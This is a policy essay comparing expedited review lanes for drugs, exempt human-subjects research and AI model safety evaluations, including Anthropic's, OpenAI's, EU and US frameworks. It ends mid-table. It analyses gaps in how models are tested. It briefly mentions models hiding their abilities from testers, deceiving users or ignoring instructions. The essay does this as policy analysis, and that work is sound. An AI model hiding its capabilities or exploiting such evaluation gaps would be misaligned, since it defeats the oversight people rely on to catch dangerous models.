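Automation that makes testing four times as fast helps a lot, but testers with a week would still miss this hazard more than half the time. They would be much more likely to find one that shows up on the first afternoon. The calculation also holds only if the automated tests check for the right thing. A fixed set of questions run overnight can miss a hazard that a curious person would have found by trying odd requests for a month.

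In 2024, Anthropic cited a related concern, rushed elicitation, as a reason to evaluate its models less often. Fewer, longer evaluations make sense if hurried ones would mostly produce false reassurance. But they also save the company work and leave longer gaps in which a model can change, so the argument holds only if testers actually get the extra time.

No published study seems to have linked testing time to later harm from AI. Such a study would be hard to do, because there are far fewer frontier models than drugs, and outsiders rarely learn how many days each group of testers had. A developer could get some evidence sooner by keeping testers working on the same version of a model after its release and recording when they first found each serious problem. A week of testing would be reasonable if nearly all the problems turned up in the first week, but if testers were still finding them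 in the third month, the model was released too early.

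## Do expedited lanes widen over time?

In the worked example of 1,000 submissions, sending more ordinary cases to the expedited lane also sent more unmentioned hazards there, even though the sorter was as good as before. Critics think expedited lanes almost always grow in this way. Testing that claim requires deciding what to count, because a lane can gain programmes without many more cases, and can take new kinds of case without any change in its rules.

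### Forty years of programmes for drugs

Since the 1980s, Congress and the FDA have kept adding ways to get drugs approved faster. The table follows the histories in *Use of US Food and Drug Administration Expedited Drug Development* (Monge, Sigelman and colleagues, 2022) and *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024), with the latest additions at the end.

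| Year | Addition |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Early consultation on drugs for life-threatening illnesses, the origin of the fast track programme |
| 1992 | Priority review and accelerated approval |
| 1997 | A law putting fast track on a statutory footing |
| 2007 | Vouchers for makers of tropical disease drugs, good for priority review of another drug |
| 2012 | Breakthrough therapy, which brings intensive FDA advice; a designation for drugs against resistant infections; vouchers for rare childhood diseases |
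| 2016 | A route for antibiotics and antifungals in small groups of patients; a designation for cell and tissue therapies; more vouchers |
| 2025 | The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher pilot |
| 2026 | Draft guidance on treatments for single patients or very small groups |

More programmes need not mean more drugs in the expedited lane, since one drug can use several. Monge and colleagues, who all worked for the FDA, studied 581 approved uses of new drugs and found only one that had breakthrough status but no other expedited programme. Counting the drugs that used at least one of the four main programmes shows whether the lane itself grew. The 2025 row below counts drugs, based on the lists in the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), while the earlier rows count each approved use separately. "Orphan" drugs have a special status for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000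 Americans.

| Year | All new drugs | Orphan drugs | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 11 of 26 (42%) | 8 of 9 (89%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |
| 2021 | 41 of 55 (75%) | 25 of 28 (89%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| 2025 | 33 of 46 (72%) | 19 of 23 (83%) | 14 of 23 (61%) |

The lane widened, mostly for drugs without orphan status. Orphan drugs also became a larger part of the total, but that explains only some of the rise. If the mix of orphan and other drugs had stayed as it was in 2008, about 70 percent of drugs would still have been in the lane at 2021 rates. The share of drugs in the lane was no higher in 2025 than in 2021, so growth may have stopped. However, figures for single years are unreliable, and the 18 percent for 2008 depends on three drugs.

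Most of these drugs got a faster review, and many got no other concession that critics would object to. In Monge's study, 330 of the 363 uses that went through any expedited programme had priority review, which doesn't change the evidence required. Accelerated approval accounted for 14 percent of the uses approved from 2008 to 2021 and 24 percent of the new drugs approved in 2025.

Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that the share of new drugs with some special designation or expedited route barely changed for three decades, at 49.0 percent between 1980 and 1992 and 49.7 percent between 1992 and 2012, then rose to 74.4 percent in the following decade. The first figure is a little inflated because the FDA gave priority at the time even to drugs that offered a modest gain. The rise came after a 2012 law that, in their reading, stopped requiring some drugs in the lane to improve on existing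 treatments. The FDA still describes accelerated approval as an option for drugs with "a meaningful advantage over available therapies", so the law may have changed practice less than its wording suggests.

### From HIV to cancer and beyond

The FDA's accelerated approval program has grown, and its main use has shifted from infectious diseases to cancer. *Recent Trends in Medicaid Spending and Use of Drugs* reports an average of 4.6 approvals a year up to 2010 and 12.9 a year in the decade after that. In the program's first ten years, 65 percent of approvals were for infectious diseases, but from 2012 to 2021, 83 percent were for cancer, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022).

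Accelerated approval has expanded into rare and neurological disease much less than one would expect from the arguments about it. Five of the 82 accelerated approvals in Monge's study were in neurology. Of the 11 new drugs that took this route in 2025, eight treat cancer, two treat a kidney disease and one, Forzinity, treats Barth syndrome. But some of the neurological approvals are among those with the weakest evidence. According to the *Report of the multistakeholder drug development round table meeting*, most Duchenne treatments on the US market gained accelerated approval because they raised levels of a partly working dystrophin, and evidence that they slow the disease is still lacking. Aducanumab followed in 2021, for Alzheimer's disease. According to *Concurrent nanotherapeutics and regulatory updates for the management of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, the FDA approved tofersen in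 April 2023 for an inherited form of the nerve disease ALS that makes up about 2 percent of cases.

### A route for one patient at a time

Some genetic conditions are so rare that a treatment may suit only one child, which makes a trial with a comparison group impossible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA's New "Plausible Mechanism Pathway" and Other Initiatives* (2025) notes that the FDA has long made allowances for such cases. The model for a more formal route was the case of KJ, a baby with a potentially fatal metabolic disorder. Doctors gave him a gene-editing treatment made for his mutation, after which he tolerated more protein and reached developmental milestones.

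In February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance for individualised treatments (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA proposes plausible mechanism pathway for ultra-rare disease therapies*). Under the draft, the company has to know the disease's biological cause and target it. The company also has to justify the lack of a randomised trial and document that the mutation is unique to the patient. Teresa Buracchio, an FDA official who helped lead the drafting, told Fierce Biotech that the agency expects large improvements, clearly different from the usual course of the disease (*FDA official confirms plausible mechanism principles not exclusive to bespoke gene therapies*).

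Officials were already talking about widening these narrow entry criteria. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, whose comment to the FDA appears in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), support the route for tiny groups of patients but want the final guidance to prevent extensions that would lower the agency's standards. They point out that the November 2025 journal article introducing the route said it would be "also available for common diseases" with unmet need, and that the head of the FDA's drug centre later said the agency would not limit it to ultra-rare diseases.

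On October 14 the FDA (2026) also announced an initiative to design a review framework for rare diseases in general, which together affect more than 30 million Americans. So far it has only asked for comments. Two weeks later the agency proposed a way to approve "plug and play" gene therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease, as Jensen (2026) reports in *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*.

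The standard route may be becoming less demanding too. In February, FDA leaders indicated that one good trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default even for common diseases, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). *From Signal to Certainty* opposes relying on one trial for the lung disease COPD. It cites an ALS drug that the FDA approved in 2022 and that left the market in 2024, after a larger trial found no benefit. If the FDA lowers the default, counts of drugs in expedited programmes will not reflect the change. They might even fall, because fewer companies would need a special route.

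### Exempt research since 1981

The exempt categories began in January 1981, when HHS's final rules settled a dispute over whether behavioural and social research with little or no risk would need review. Federal officials had proposed rules that left the question open, and the final rules gave this research "broad exemptions". The Common Rule, published in 1991, extended a similar policy to many other federal departments. Its latest revision, which took general effect in 2019, increased the number of exempt categories from six to eight, according to *Interpretation Revised Common Rule Exemptions* (2018) by SACHRP, HHS's advisory committee on research ethics.

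The revision increased the number of exempt categories from six to eight and also changed most of the old ones. CITI Program's *Final Rule Material Changes to Exempt Determination Process* (2018) lists four of them as revised, one as replaced and only the food-tasting category as unchanged. Category 2 now includes surveys that record people's names alongside sensitive answers, subject to limited IRB review. Category 5 used to cover federal agencies' own studies of public programmes. It now also covers studies that an agency only supports, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Common Rule Exemptions Focus 2018*. Studies that once needed expedited review can therefore be exempt, which Young gives as a reason exemptions were increasing. At the VA's hospitals, the exempt share of active studies more than tripled between 2016 and 2024.

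Universities can widen the lane further. The Common Rule does not cover research without federal ties, so an institution can write its own rules for it, often called a flexibility policy. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Exempt Review and Approval* allows studies that fit either a federal category or the university's own flexibility criteria. It also allows "umbrella" protocols without federal funding, under which a laboratory can run a series of related studies after a single review. Researchers may revise survey questions or make minor changes to a benign intervention without new approval if the risks and aims stay the same.

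The same policy is stricter than federal law in other respects. It requires every exempt study to carry no more than minimal risk and does not use exemption categories 7 and 8. It also does not let researchers decide for themselves whether their studies are exempt, perhaps because the university wants less paperwork for surveys but still wants someone to look at them.

### Why the lanes grew

One explanation is that each extension becomes an argument for the next. The clearest case is Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where the FDA approved eteplirsen in 2016 based on a tiny rise in the protein dystrophin. It then accepted dystrophin again for golodirsen, viltolarsen and casimersen, although nobody had yet confirmed that eteplirsen worked. Viltolarsen later missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial.

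Surrogates seem to be reused in the same way, but on a larger scale, for cancer drugs. Domike, Raju and colleagues (2024), in *Expediting treatments in the 21st century*, found that each surrogate used for accelerated approval in cancer was used for an average of 5.4 diseases, compared with 1.1 outside cancer. They regard this as an advantage, because many cancers develop in similar ways and each use of a surrogate adds evidence about it. Their argument is reasonable when someone checks the earlier cases before relying on them, as happened with HIV, but the dystrophin approvals had no such support.

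If precedent had kept letting in weaker candidates, more candidates should have failed. The figures in Beakes-Read and colleagues allow a rough test that excludes approvals whose outcome was still undecided at the end of 2021.

| Approved in | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Withdrawn, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 44 | 6 | 12% |
| 2002–2011 | 44 | 12 | 21% |
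| 2012–2021 | 51 | 14 | 22% |

The failure rate rose as the expedited lane's main use shifted from HIV to cancer, then levelled off. The numbers are small enough that the rise could be due to chance, and 102 approvals from the last decade were still undecided. The table gives little support to the claim that standards have slipped continuously, though it can't be used to identify drugs that gained full approval without proof that patients lived longer or better.

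Better science accounts for some of the growth. Beakes-Read and colleagues, who work for the drug company Amgen, credit new targeted cancer drugs and better-established surrogates. Monge and colleagues point out that researchers can now divide a common cancer into genetic subtypes, each with fewer than 200,000 patients, so more cancer drugs qualify for orphan status even though the limit hasn't changed. Dividing cancers this way often makes medical sense, since a drug aimed at one mutation may not help patients without it. But a criterion written for rare diseases now covers parts of common ones. About 85 percent of the accelerated approvals in Monge's study had orphan status.

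European regulators use expedited review far less than American ones, though both have the same science. Between August 2024 and August 2025, around 63 percent of the novel drugs approved in the United States had an expedited review, compared with about 4 percent in the European Union, according to Pink Sheet's *38 Versus Just 2*. The United States has more programmes to count, which may exaggerate the difference. Even so, a gap that large must depend a good deal on how strictly officials set the entry criteria and how readily they apply them.

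Pressure from organised beneficiaries explains how expedited lanes begin better than how they grow. Domike and colleagues, some of whom work for a rare-disease patient group, credit patients' campaigns with both the 1983 orphan drug law and accelerated approval. But by 2008 nearly nine in ten orphan drugs already used the expedited programmes, and the growth since then has been among other drugs. The makers of those drugs also gain from a faster route and can lobby for one, so pressure from companies could still explain the growth. In research ethics, the beneficiaries disagreed. Investigators liked the wider exemptions, but their universities worried about liability and often kept reviewing exempt research.

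The idea that officials widen lanes because they are judged on speed is less convincing. The FDA does advertise its speed, and its list of efficiencies for 2025 includes meeting the deadline for 44 of 46 new drugs and approving 32 of them before any other country. But a reviewer who worries about deadlines has a good reason to refuse priority status, which shortens the time for review by four months. And the share of drugs with a special route hardly changed in the two decades after Congress introduced the deadlines. Pressure for speed probably matters more to the agency's leaders, who can announce a new programme without having to review the applications themselves.

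Hidden misses could make any of these pressures harder to resist. Suppose officials go on widening a lane until they see *v* failures per 100 cases, and a share *d* of failures ever comes to light. Then, in simplified form,

actual failures per 100 cases when they stop = *v* ÷ *d*

If the people who run an expedited lane keep widening it until they see one failure per 100 cases, and half of all failures come to light, they stop when the true rate is two per 100. If only a tenth come to light, they stop at ten per 100. Exempt research is at the end of this range where few failures come to light. At Reno, an exemption lasts for the life of the project, and the yearly check is for whether the study is still active, not whether it has hurt anyone. Accelerated approval grew even though confirmatory trials bring far more failures to light, so hidden failures can't be the whole explanation for why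 lanes widen.

For exempt research, the best rival explanation for the widening is that the old rules demanded too much review. The Federal Register lists "reducing burden, delay, and ambiguity" among the aims of the revision, and most surveys probably never needed a committee. Some harmless work still doesn't qualify for exemption. Christine DeLussey of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia told Young that a study sending adults text-message reminders for three months needed expedited review because three months is not "brief". The revision corrected a real problem, but nobody can say whether it has gone too far, because hardly anyone checks what happens in exempt studies.

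### When a lane narrows

The clearest case of narrowing is the FDA's review of cancer drug approvals that follow-up trials had failed to confirm. Between late December 2020 and early March 2021, Bristol Myers Squibb, AstraZeneca, Merck and Roche each gave up one approved use of a cancer drug after consulting the agency. In April the FDA took six more approvals to a public meeting of its cancer advisers, and between that meeting and the end of the year companies gave up another four unconfirmed approvals. The agency called another meeting but cancelled it because the company gave up its approval first.

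The FDA would not tell Mezher what had prompted the review. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, had faulted the agency's oversight in 2016, and researchers had criticised it again in 2019, so complaints alone had not been enough. It probably helped that the trials had already failed, most of them by not showing a survival benefit, which left companies with little to argue in front of a public panel. It probably also helped that the first four drugs had other approved uses, so each company lost one use but could keep selling its drug. Makena had no other approved use, and its maker fought withdrawal for years.

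The review removed drugs already in the lane but did not change the entry criteria. About six weeks after the advisers' meeting, another part of the FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval. According to *A review of public comments*, a senior official had told that drug's advisory committee that the agency was not considering accelerated approval, so the committee never discussed whether clearing amyloid was a good surrogate. The 2022 law tightened the rules on confirmatory trials, but only after the public row over aducanumab's approval.

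Officials have also refused to widen a lane after a disappointing trial result. UniQure wanted approval for a Huntington's disease gene therapy by comparing its patients with the normal course of the disease, much as the plausible mechanism framework allows. The FDA refused, having seen data from a small randomised trial that a senior official called "stone-cold and negative" after one year. UniQure replied that Huntington's progresses too slowly for a year's data on about ten untreated patients to mean much. That may be true, but it is also a reason to distrust a favourable comparison with patients outside the trial.

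The exempt categories have narrowed at least once without any such evidence. The old wording of Category 1, shown in the University of Northern Colorado's *Exempt Comparison Chart*, covered research on normal teaching practices with no condition about harm. The revised version excludes studies likely to harm students' learning or the assessment of their teachers. The drafters could add that condition because they were already rewriting the rule, an opportunity that had taken more than 25 years to arrive.

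## How AI models are sorted into full and light review

The US government took more than 25 years to revise the exempt categories, but AI companies change their rules much faster. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, since September 2023. A developer releases too many models and updates to test them all thoroughly, so it needs a quick way to decide which might be dangerous. The rules written so far rely on measurements, staff judgement, or comparison with a model that has already passed.

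### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, called for a full assessment of its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months in any case. Effective compute is a measure of scale that combines the computation spent on training a model with gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new model does as well on the relevant tests as the old one would have done with four times the training computation, its effective compute has risen fourfold. The three-month limit covered improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and better prompts or software.

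In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. According to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter cycle had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. In its notes on past versions, Anthropic (2026) adds that its latest evaluations had finished three days late because teams had used the time to improve elicitation. The company also admitted that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

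These admissions support the change, since a test that omits basic techniques gives little reassurance however often a company runs it. But a longer interval also lets a model change more between full assessments. If effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year, then

months until a fourfold rise = 12 × ln 4 ÷ ln *G*

Anthropic's policy uses ninefold growth a year as its example of ordinary progress, with computation and efficiency each tripling. Its example of progress at double that rate is 81-fold growth a year.

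| Growth in a year | Time to a fourfold rise | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 3-fold | 9-fold |

At the slower pace, a model reaches the calendar limit first, so the 2024 change allowed it to grow threefold between full assessments instead of 1.7-fold. At the faster pace, the fourfold rule would require an assessment after less than four months, so the longer calendar limit would hardly matter except for fine-tuning. Anthropic had no measure of the gains from fine-tuning and could only go by the time elapsed.

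The same revision removed a safety margin. The 2023 policy had called for tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six short of a dangerous capability. With a full assessment after every fourfold rise, a model that had barely passed could reach at most two thirds of the dangerous level before its next assessment. Anthropic found that it could not predict the margin with confidence, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to show it. It switched to informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round. This was more honest than claiming a precision it didn't have, but without the margin there was no longer a clear reason to consider a fourfold rise safe and a fivefold rise unsafe.

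### What happened below the trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the mature form of this sorting. Staff first ran automated tests in the domains where the company feared catastrophe. If the new model showed less than a fourfold gain, and less than six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, the rule was that "no further testing is necessary".

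A model above the trigger got a full review, which Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month. Staff had to map the ways someone might misuse the model and argue that they had not overlooked a serious one, whereas light review did not require anyone to ask whether there was a danger outside the tests. They also had to test a version without the safety training that might hide its abilities, using the resources a realistic attacker would have. If they could not show that the model was well short of a dangerous threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it.

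The policy did let the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, order a full assessment of any model for any reason. An IRB member who does expedited review can similarly send a study to the full board. But the IRB member has read the study, whereas the officer might know little about a minor update unless somebody told him about it.

Version 2.2 handled gradual change well because Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had fully assessed. If each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the first three releases after a full assessment have 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times the compute of the assessed model, and the fourth, at 5.1 times, triggers a new assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, none of these releases would have triggered one. Device law lets companies compare a new device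 with only its immediate predecessor, by using that predecessor as the predicate.

The rule was weaker on dangers for which Anthropic had not yet set thresholds. Version 2.2 had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research. Hacking was on a separate list of abilities that needed more study, and the company promised to test for it before or after release. A model that had become much better at hacking would probably also have improved on the coding tests in the preliminary screen, so the rule might have caught it anyway, but only by luck. A year later, hacking was the ability that most worried the US government.

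### From a number to a judgement

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold rule. Under version 3.0 and later versions, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Between reports, a new release requires a separate analysis only if Anthropic judges the model "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. An internal model requires one within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that it poses significantly greater risks. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

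Anthropic explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The company therefore separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This reasoning is a serious argument against promising to pause regardless of what competitors do, but it doesn't apply to measuring how much a model has changed, which takes few resources and gives competitors no advantage.

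A better explanation is that the tests had stopped giving clear results. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. It had decided to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. A numerical trigger is of little use if the numbers no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. But a vague trigger is also a problem, because the people applying it usually want to release the model.

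Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff compared a new public model with those in the most recent risk report. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, they compare it with every model whose relevant risks the company has publicly analysed, including in a system card. The comparison probably changed in May, when Anthropic wrote in the changelog only that it had refined its approach to these updates.

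Suppose model A is in Anthropic's latest risk report. Model B is significantly more capable, so Anthropic analyses it separately in its system card. Model C is slightly more capable than B. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have compared C with A and written another analysis. Under version 3.4, it can compare C with B and doesn't have to write another analysis. This saves work, and it is reasonable if the analysis of B was thorough.

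But if C also has a system card that discusses the same risks, it can serve as the comparison for model D. Small steps can add up, as they do with medical devices. If staff regard a 1.5-fold rise as insignificant, three such steps make a 3.4-fold rise without a separate analysis. The next risk report should end this chain of comparisons, because it has to cover every public model. But a report can describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that cutoff could wait about seven months for the next report.

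Light review at Anthropic still includes a system card, and the company tests many models well beyond what its policy requires. It also sorts models within its risk reports, because the policy allows it to analyse similar models together. The part on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concentrates on Mythos 5 and a system called Model 2, and covers all other models in about a page. That may be enough if the other models are weaker versions of those two.

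Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2. Two days earlier, the company had announced a pause stricter than anything in the policy's timetable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks fit, and presumably resume in the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes its recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

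### OpenAI's automated first look

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, also used a numerical trigger. It called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, which was stricter than Anthropic's trigger. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), instead applies to any new or updated release with "a plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous capability that existing safeguards do not address.

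The company said it made the revision because new methods of training models to reason had unlocked abilities with less training than before, so it could release better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Such gains are also a reason to distrust triggers based on the amount of training, though effective compute was supposed to account for better methods.

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release and any major change to an old one, such as publishing its weights. It covers minor updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This condition is close to circular, because someone has to test an update to discover an unexpected improvement, but the framework doesn't require its tests for an update that nobody expects to have improved much. OpenAI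 may notice the improvement in the tests it runs for commercial reasons, which would show a gain in general coding but might miss a gain in troubleshooting a virus culture.

OpenAI then sorts covered models again. It runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on all of them. It sets scores in advance that suggest a model may be near a dangerous threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders, reviews the results. The group can recommend no further action if a model stays below those scores, or ask for a "deep dive" if the group wants more evidence. A deep dive may include human experts attacking the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

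A dangerous model gets a deep dive, the most searching kind of test, only if OpenAI counts it as covered and the automated tests or the committee then flag it. If each step works nine times in ten, about one dangerous model in five never gets a deep dive. OpenAI knows the automated tests are fallible, so it treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do and says that periodic deep dives should check whether the tests are right. Statisticians recommend this remedy for verification bias, but it works only if some of the deep dives are on models that passed the automated tests. The framework sets no schedule for these checks and no rule for choosing the models.

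OpenAI deliberately limits the dangers it tracks to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. To be added, a danger must be plausible, severe, new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring measurement makes sense for a framework built on thresholds, but it means that a danger nobody knows how to test for cannot send a model to full review. OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities that need more research, including a model's ability to hide what it can do from testers. In 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to usage rules and monitoring.

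Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards, though not its tests, in response to what competitors do. For example, if a rival released a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, with hardly any protection, OpenAI could lower its own requirements in that area. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and publicly acknowledge that it was lowering them. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's.

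The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards achieve little if attackers can turn to a rival's less protected model. That is persuasive if the rival's model is as useful to an attacker as OpenAI's, but much less so if it is harder to use or worse at the other tasks an attack requires. Keeping stronger safeguards than the rival prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it still lets the least careful developer determine how far OpenAI's standards may fall. Since February, Anthropic's policy has allowed a similar argument about marginal risk. When that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee it, must both approve the risk report.

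### Models that were not "frontier" or not finished

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In the second version of the framework, released the same week, OpenAI promises to publish test results for "major deployments" but does not define the term. GPT-4.1 may well have been no more dangerous than the company's existing models, but outsiders had no test results to judge by, because OpenAI had decided the model needed less scrutiny and so published none.

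In 2024 Google set a goal like Anthropic's, to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as "experimental" without the model card in which it normally reports on safety, and published the card about three weeks later. Google said that it had tested the model before release, and that it publishes model cards once a model is past the experimental stage.

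This argument has some merit, since a model may change during a trial period and an early report would soon be out of date. But a model's hazards do not depend on whether its maker considers it finished. In medicine, an experimental drug gets more supervision than an approved one, and only people who have agreed to take part in a trial can have it. Under Google's label, by contrast, the public could use the model before the report was published.

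OpenAI's rules for the most dangerous models were also unfinished. Its 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of any model that reaches "Critical", the highest level of danger, until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not specified any at the time, and expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewriting was under way by August 2026, after the Astra model had come close to the Critical level for hacking. New monitoring was adding about 20 percent to the computation required. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

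OpenAI did what it had said it would do and did not argue that Astra fell short of the threshold. But it was writing the requirements for Critical models when the product that had to meet them was already finished or nearly finished. The FDA has usually had the opposite problem of applying old criteria to new drugs. Writing the criteria late lets a company fit them to the real hazard, but also to what it can deliver by the launch date.

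### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU code of practice covers AI models that pose "systemic risk", the EU's legal term for a risk of large-scale harm. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. A developer that has signed the code normally has to put these models through the full process of assessing and reducing risks, but it can skip parts of that process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. It makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as hacking or biological weapons.

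To qualify for light review, a model first needs a suitable reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or have been through the full process, with its developer finding the risks acceptable and the EU's AI Office receiving the report. The new model's developer must also know the reference model well. Under the code, developers automatically meet this condition for their own models. Finally, there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

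The new model must then score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences, on relevant light benchmarks, which are quick automated tests. This limit is sensible because, for most of these risks, a less capable model can do less harm. Larger tests are more likely to detect that a new model is more capable. Suppose the reference model answers 60 percent of questions about hacking correctly, the new model's true rate is 65 percent, and the developer dismisses any gap that chance would produce more than one time in twenty. The new model would pass about three times in four on a test of 200 questions, but only about one time in twenty on a test of 2,000. Using several benchmarks helps because the new model has to stay within the limit on all of them.

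The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, or know of any difference in its design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would make the harm more likely. This condition can catch changes that benchmark scores miss. If a company gives a model access to users' email accounts, for example, it ought to see that the comparison no longer holds, even though the scores are the same. But the condition covers only differences that the company knows about or could reasonably foresee, and light testing is poor at finding others. The makers of metal hip implants could have satisfied a similar condition before anyone had measured cobalt in patients' blood.

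A model that meets all these conditions needs no independent outside evaluators for the risk concerned. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company also decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month. Between full assessments, OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations, for instance when it updates a model, to see whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report.

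If a reference model later loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers that it is more dangerous than its developer thought, the newer model's developer has six months to find another reference that the model matches or complete whatever it had skipped. This is much better than US device law, under which a recalled predicate's descendants can stay on sale with no new review. But developers release new models every few months, so in six months many users might have moved on before anyone had properly tested the model they were using.

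### Can comparisons form a chain?

Device law went wrong partly because a cleared device could become the predicate, or reference for comparison, for the next one. The EU code seems designed to prevent this. If model B skips outside evaluation because it resembles model A, it has not been through the full process, so it should not be able to serve as the reference for model C. The developer has to compare C directly with A, so small permitted differences cannot accumulate.

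Under the clause on lost references, a developer may still have to complete the parts of the full process that it skipped, which suggests that its model has not yet completed that process. This is the better reading, but a developer might object that its model did complete the process because the code itself excused it from those parts. The code would be safer with an explicit rule that a model accepted by comparison cannot be a reference.

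The exception for models already on the market resembles the one Congress made for devices sold before 1976. It has the same fault in principle, since some of those models were never reviewed to the code's standard, but the fault should matter less each year. An AI developer can use an old model only as an upper limit on a new model's dangerous abilities, whereas a device company could add new features to an old hip implant. A frontier model from late 2026 would outscore anything from before July 2025 on almost any serious test of those abilities, so the old references are useful mainly for small, cheap models.

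The ceiling is less helpful for risks that do not grow with ability. A model might score lower than its reference model on every test of skill and still be more inclined to deceive users or ignore their instructions. The code requires developers to consider differences in behaviour, but a company has to look for them to find them, and a light benchmark of chemistry or coding questions would not reveal them.

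Two other gaps remain even if chains are impossible. A developer that looks for qualified outside evaluators and finds none may go ahead without them, so a model can complete the full process and become a reference without any outside testing. Developers also compare models one risk at a time, so they could match a new model to one reference for hacking and to another for loss of control. DePuy's hip likewise took its features from separate predicates, and no earlier device had combined them. A model that is no better at hacking than one reference and no more independent than another could still be the first to combine that level of hacking skill with that level of independence. A careful developer would recognise the combination as a new way to cause harm, and the code would then require full review.

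### The unpublished American framework

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The framework is known to involve tests of hacking ability, but without its text, outsiders cannot tell how capable a model must be to qualify, whether an update to an old model counts, or what happens to a model that does badly.

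Thirty days is about the same as 20 business days, which is suitable for most evaluations under the EU code. But it is the longest access envisaged in the order, so a developer could hand over a model a few days before launch and still comply. Even if the government had enough testers to use all thirty days, they would find only about 39 percent of hazards that take 60 days to find on average.

A secret threshold prevents developers from training a model to finish just below it only if they don't know the threshold either. Companies that take part presumably have to know roughly which models to submit, so the secrecy mainly affects customers, researchers and smaller competitors. It also makes it impossible to check whether officials treat similar models alike.

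In June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, which showed that the government could also act outside any framework. In effect, officials sorted models one at a time and after release. This power is valuable because officials can use it against hazards that no written criterion mentions. It would be easier to defend if the department had to publish its reasons afterwards, as the FDA does when it withdraws a drug.

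### Who chooses the lane

In nearly all these systems, the developer decides how much review its own model needs.

| Rule | Who chooses the lane | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|
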